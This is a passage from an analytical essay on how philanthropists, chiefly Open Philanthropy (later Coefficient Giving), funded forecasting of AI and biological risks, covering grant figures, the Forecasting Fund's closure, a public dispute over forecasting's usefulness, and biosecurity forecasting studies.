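2. A perfect forecast would move the money to AI one time in five, and save 58,000 more lives when it did. That averages 11,600 lives, worth about $52 million at $4,500 each.
3. A more realistic study might identify the correct figure 70% of the time. If it pointed to 10%, the funder's credence in that figure would rise from 20% to 37%, and it would switch to AI. Allowing for the study's mistakes, the average gain is about 3,600 lives, worth $16 million.
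4. A study that was right 55% of the time could raise the credence only to 23%. Health would still look slightly better, so the study would be worth nothing.

Nobody knows how often forecasts about 2100 are right, so a funder has to guess whether it is buying the study in step 3 or the one in step 4. The study's value also depends on whether the funder will act on the result. If there is a one-in-ten chance of that, the $16 million value falls to $1.6 million. Publishing the forecast lets other funders use it for free, which raises its value if any of them might change a decision because of it.

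In March 2025, when the American government was cutting foreign aid, GiveWell paid Good Judgment $72,000 for superforecasts of future aid. Open Philanthropy paid the other half, according to a note reproduced by Longterm Wiki. At $4,500 per life saved, the forecasts had to lead to grants that saved 32 more lives to justify their $144,000 cost. GiveWell (2025) combined the answers of 25 superforecasters with those of 11 outside experts, its own staff and users of the forecasting site Metaculus. In *Response to Foreign Aid Cuts*, GiveWell reports a forecast of a possible 50% cut in American global health funding and says it is expanding its search for grants in response. The superforecasters' contribution can't be separated from the rest, but GiveWell at least had money to allocate and a question whose answer affected where the money should go.

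### Grants to forecasters

Open Philanthropy began funding forecasting in 2015, and its early contracts for AI forecasts were small. Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* describes one for $121,124, under which the company Hypermind worked with Metaculus on a tournament about AI hardware, benchmark scores, research trends and economic effects. Open Philanthropy also lists a $100,000 grant to Metaculus for an AI tournament. The larger grants came later:

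| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Metaculus | $5.5 million | Forecasting platform |
| December 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute | $6.3 million | Research on forecasting methods and a new platform |
| April 2023 | Metaculus | $3 million | Forecasting platform |
| April 2024 | Metaculus | $2.75 million | Forecasting platform |
| August 2024 | RAND | $3.4 million | Forecasting platform |
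| October 2024 | Forecasting Research Institute | $1.07 million | Panel of AI experts (LEAP) |
| February 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute | $10.08 million | General support |

With smaller grants and the $75,000 award for the XPT, the institute's total comes to about $17.8 million and Metaculus's to about $11.9 million.

The stated aims became more practical over time. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* says that in 2022 the funder hoped a better platform would help it, its grantees and others plan work on extreme risks from AI and engineered pathogens. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* describes the December 2022 funding as support for forecasting "as a tool to improve public policy and reduce existential risk". By 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* also mentioned making forecasts more relevant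 to high-stakes policy decisions and identifying early warning signals.

Open Philanthropy made forecasting a programme of its own in early 2024. In *New Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) announced a team of two, which took over work from the AI governance staff. The team wanted to get decision-makers to use forecasts, and to fund forecasts that could plausibly influence their choices. Tereick said the team didn't yet know which type of project was most promising and would probably try several. By 2025 the programme had made 31 grants worth more than $44 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting*. The LEAP grant came out of the AI budget, so the programme's figures don't include all of the funder's spending on forecasts of AI.

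### The Forecasting Fund closes

The programme became the Forecasting Fund when Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and it lasted only a few more months. In the fund's last call for proposals, Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8–10 million on AI systems that make forecasts or help people reason well. It stopped taking applications on 7 February 2026, and on 25 February it told applicants that it was winding down the fund. It would still assess their proposals but expected to pay for fewer of them.

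The fund closed on 30 March. Coefficient Giving gave no reason in either notice, but says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It may have concluded that forecasting had achieved too little, or that forecasts of AI belong with its other AI grants. The continuing grants fit both explanations, but the cut to a funding call that had just closed suggests that money for forecasting became harder to get.

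Coefficient Giving's call said forecasts should be "action-guiding", which is a good test of whether one is worth buying. Its example of a forecast that fails the test was a candidate's chance of winning an election rising from 45% to 60%. The election matters to millions of people, but few of them should do anything differently because of the change. A forecast of emissions with and without a particular carbon tax is more useful, because a government can choose whether to have the tax. By this standard, a single probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 is a poor purchase unless the buyer has a budget that depends on it.

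The closure will take time to affect the largest recipient, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose three-year grant from 2025 should last until early 2028.

### The dispute about results

Marcus Abramovitch argued in 2026 that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year and had made tens of thousands of dollars on real-money markets, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. He estimated that effective altruist sources had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without showing that it had improved anyone's decisions. He gave no breakdown, but the total included investments in companies such as Manifold, and the Open Philanthropy programme alone accounts for more than $44 million.

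Josh Rosenberg, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, replied at length and disclosed his conflict of interest. He shared many of Abramovitch's concerns but was more positive about what forecasting had done and could do.

Abramovitch's main complaint is that he can point to hens out of cages, lives saved by malaria nets and laws on AI, but not to a decision that forecasting improved. Rosenberg answered that much of the evidence is confidential. He said that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when to apply stronger safeguards, advised senior American national security officials, and contributed to research at American and British agencies. Outsiders can't check these claims, but the institute shows the details to its funders so they can judge the work's value. The main funder had access to those details and still closed the Forecasting Fund, which is weak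 evidence that the confidential cases didn't persuade it to keep a separate programme.

Influence over a company's safety policy could also be harmful. One critic argued that superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk are too low, and that advice based on them may have made these policies worse. Rosenberg replied that the institute's work with companies had mostly covered biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and experts tend to agree. His reply answers the worry about the 0.38% extinction estimate, but agreement between the two groups doesn't show that the advice was good.

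Rosenberg also offered some public evidence. The institute has done commissioned research for Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, and it was told that the XPT played a part in the call for better AI benchmarks. Its work appears in the International AI Safety Report, RAND reports and major newspapers, and it has presented to the Congressional Budget Office and the British technology department. Citations show that people read the forecasts, but they are weak evidence that the forecasts changed a budget. Clancy called the XPT's forecasts the "gold standard" for future biological catastrophes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, but that paper was not a grant decision.

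Abramovitch compared forecasting to blockchain, a tool whose enthusiasts look for problems it might solve. He thinks funders should start with a problem and then choose a tool. Rosenberg's best answer is that the institute now asks questions that decision-makers need answered, such as how much a particular safeguard would reduce a particular risk. Prediction markets handle such questions badly. They also offer little reward for forecasts of distant or very unlikely events, and they discourage traders from sharing their reasons. The institute can pay experts and superforecasters to answer such questions and explain their reasoning.

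They also disagreed about how long funders should wait for results. Abramovitch accepts that a funder may make several long-shot bets in the hope of one large success, but says it must then stop funding the ones that fail. If forecasting worked, he would expect money to go to teams that answer important questions, but most of it has gone to platforms and tools. Rosenberg replied that the early work was largely academic, and that serious attempts to connect forecasts to decisions began only in the last few years. The institute was a little over three years old. That excuse is reasonable for the institute but weaker for the platforms, which had been receiving large grants since 2022 with the stated goal of improving decisions.

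Rosenberg thinks forecasting should be compared with think tanks and data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread out and hard to measure. Philanthropists and governments spend billions on AI, and he considers it reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on clarifying the facts. The 2025 grant averages $3.4 million a year, about a third of 1% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI in 2026. The institute's work would pay for itself if it made that spending half a per cent more effective. This is the value-of-information argument in its most favourable form, and Abramovitch distrusts it because people are bad at estimating small percentages. Rosenberg's critics could fairly ask which grants changed and by how much, but one well-redirected $10 million grant might be enough to produce the required effect.

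Abramovitch argued that funding for forecasting continued because forecasting is part of effective altruist culture. In this view, it is an enjoyable game in which players can be right when others are wrong, and can spend an afternoon moving a market from 57% to 53% while feeling that they are improving the world. Rosenberg distinguished the institute's paid panels from betting sites of this kind. The criticism probably applies more to a site with thousands of hobbyists than to a survey of virologists.

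Rosenberg conceded several faults:

- Typical experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and the institute hasn't yet shown which experts to trust instead.
- Forecasts work best beside detailed research reports, which often don't exist.
- Few of the experts it recruits expect AI to transform the world as soon as the leaders of AI companies do, so it can't fully test one view against the other.
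- Its influence falls far short of what he had hoped for, and he is uncertain whether forecasting research will have enough impact in future.

He was more optimistic about automation, expecting AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper and faster before long. That would help a ministry that wants an answer about a confidential plan within a day. A funder with no decision due soon could wait for the cheaper forecasts, and meanwhile pay for human panels mainly where it needs a record to test AI forecasts against.

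Abramovitch's claim is too strong if "forecasting" includes every kind of forecast. Estimates of when transformative AI would arrive influenced Open Philanthropy's priorities from 2016, and in 2026 Berger cited people's forecasting records when he explained his change of mind. But the funder's own staff and advisers produced the early estimates, so their influence is evidence that forecasts can affect funding, but much weaker evidence for paying platforms to collect them.

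### Forecasts of AI and biological risk

The study that best fits Rosenberg's description is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios in which language models had reached a stated level of ability, and for further scenarios in which companies and governments had responded.

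| Situation | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards would stop users from tricking a model into giving dangerous help, and the law would require companies that sell custom DNA to check their customers and orders. Coefficient Giving's 2025 appeal to other donors cited the rise to 1.5%, but the last two rows are more useful to a government because the difference between them estimates the effect of these measures.

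If non-experts could make influenza, the safeguards would cut the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. If an epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, that cut would prevent an expected 850 deaths a year. About 36 would be American deaths if deaths were proportional to population, and preventing them would be worth roughly $500 million a year at $14.2 million per death. This is a minimum, because a real epidemic could kill far more people. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a separate model of attacks by individuals, estimates that a rise in annual risk from 0.1% to 0.6% would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year. That implies about 2 million deaths per epidemic, which would make the safeguards worth about $10 billion a year to Americans. A government could compare either figure with the cost of requiring the safeguards, though one considering only the screening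 law would need a forecast for that law alone.

The panel did much worse at predicting when the danger would arrive. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A government that relied on the panel's dates would have started preparing more than five years late, even if the panel's estimates of the safeguards were perfect.

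A later study tested some of the same beliefs against an experiment. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result:

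| Novices who completed all three tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With the internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| With the internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. The groups were small, so the ranking is only suggestive. The experiment also offers limited reassurance, because it used models from mid-2025 and its percentages represent only about five successes in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

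After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasts should respond to evidence in this way, but the starting median was much lower than the first study implied. That study's median expert had said the risk would be 1.5% once AI matched the virologists, which had happened by the second survey. The two panels were different people, and some of the second may not have known about o3 or accepted that it passed. Still, the gap suggests that people overstate how much a hypothetical event would change their minds. A government that uses such forecasts to set a tripwire should ask the forecasters again when something crosses it.

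Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the results of a repeat experiment would change their forecasts. If a quarter of novices succeeded with language models and only 5% without, the median estimate of the chance of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. But the forecasters expected only 7% to succeed with the models in 2026 and 11% in 2030. So, by their own forecasts, another trial would probably not change their view of the risk much. A funder might pay for one anyway, because similar forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI improves.

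### Government buyers

Philanthropy paid for much of a public platform that has supplied forecasts to American agencies. The platform began as Foretell at Georgetown University, became INFER at the University of Maryland in 2022, and moved in 2024 to RAND, which renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND says that INFER had seed funding from Open Philanthropy and hoped to expand to classified government sites. In August 2024, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform*, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $3.4 million over two years, which RAND's president chose to spend on a forecasting platform.

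The initiative's staff describe its first year in RAND (2024). They collected forecasts for RAND researchers on Russian propaganda before the German elections, China's ability to make advanced chip-making machines, and security in Africa. For an unnamed "U.S. government stakeholder", they collected forecasts on economic crises, conflict in the South China Sea and Chinese AI, among other subjects. The chip forecasts come closest to AI policy because they concerned the effect of American export controls. A researcher said the results "will help inform proposed policy actions". The staff do not name any official who made a different decision because of the forecasts, though they were writing only a few months after the launch.

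The initiative has since ended. RAND's archive of its questions and accuracy scores shows that 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions over seven seasons. RAND doesn't say there why or when the initiative closed. The two-year gift would have run out in about August 2026, and no government agency appears to have taken over the cost. An agency that relied on the forecasts would have had a reason to pay for them, though the apparent lack of government funding doesn't prove they were useless to officials.

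The founder of Cultivate Labs, which built the platform, has sold forecasting tools to more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks over twenty years. He says that clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers didn't use the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. Employees lost interest when they saw that their forecasts were being ignored. A manager who acts on an unwelcome forecast may have to admit a mistake or give up some control over a decision. He adds that a supplier to government needs former senior officials just to arrange a meeting, and that contracts can take months or prove impossible to get.

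He has an interest in blaming his customers instead of his product, and customers who leave don't always give their real reasons. But because he sells forecasts, he has little to gain by saying that buyers ignore them, so his account deserves some weight. It also fits the British and American governments' preference for evidence from incidents and tests. An official who spends money on a danger that never appears may have to defend the expense, and citing a 2% forecast is a weak defence when nobody can show that 2% was right.

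If he is right, more accuracy won't help much, because the problem is getting forecasts used. He would spend any extra money on that, for example by having leaders agree in advance how a given result will change a decision. He also finds that senior people rarely respond to a number such as 63% on its own, but respond more when it is part of a description of a few plausible futures. Both changes cost little compared with a new platform. In the value-of-information example, raising the chance that the funder acts from one in ten to one in two would make the same $16 million study five times as valuable.

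### Conflicts of interest

Coefficient Giving spends heavily on AI safety and is also the main known funder of estimates of how dangerous AI is. A funder in that position can influence the estimates without asking anyone to change them, by choosing which questions to pay for, suggesting participants, or renewing the grants of people whose results it likes. For example, Open Philanthropy's staff helped choose the worried side in the adversarial collaboration. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Forecasting Project* describes that project as meant to bring together people who disagreed, so the staff's involvement made sense there, but it would be a serious flaw in a survey of experts.

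Little in the record so far suggests that the institute adjusts its results to suit its funder. Open Philanthropy gave the XPT a $75,000 award for challenging its views, but a funder could give that much just to look open-minded. The later funding is better evidence. After the institute published the XPT results, Open Philanthropy gave it $10.08 million, more than its first large grant, and the institute has continued to publish low estimates from superforecasters since then.

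Recipients may still hold back from criticising a funder. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Sempere (2026) said he felt "a bit more free to speak" about the programme now that a grant related to his newsletter would not be renewed. This is one person's comment, and he doesn't say that anyone pressured him, but a forecaster with one dominant funder can recognise the risk of criticising it without being warned.

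The closure of the Forecasting Fund has made this harder to manage, because the staff who pay for forecasts of AI risk now work for a fund whose budget is easier to defend if the risk is high. The AI budget had already paid for the LEAP panel, though, and the panel's superforecasters still put the chance of catastrophe this century at only 2.4%. Some commentators welcomed the closure because forecasting grants will presumably have to meet the same standards as other AI grants, which should favour useful forecasts.

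The institute plans to identify "top AI forecasters" and to collect more forecasts from people who expect AI to transform the world soon. Both steps are reasonable because the existing panels have often underestimated progress. But people who expect fast progress also tend to give higher estimates of catastrophe, so choosing forecasters for their record of predicting AI capabilities could raise the published risk estimate without any new evidence about danger. To reduce suspicion, the institute could set the selection rule before it sees anyone's estimate of catastrophe and publish the old panel's estimate beside the new one.

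A second funder would also help, particularly one with no AI safety budget to defend. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy split the cost of the foreign aid forecasts equally and published them. A finance ministry or an insurer could co-fund an AI panel on the same terms, and would have its own reasons to object if the questions favoured one answer.
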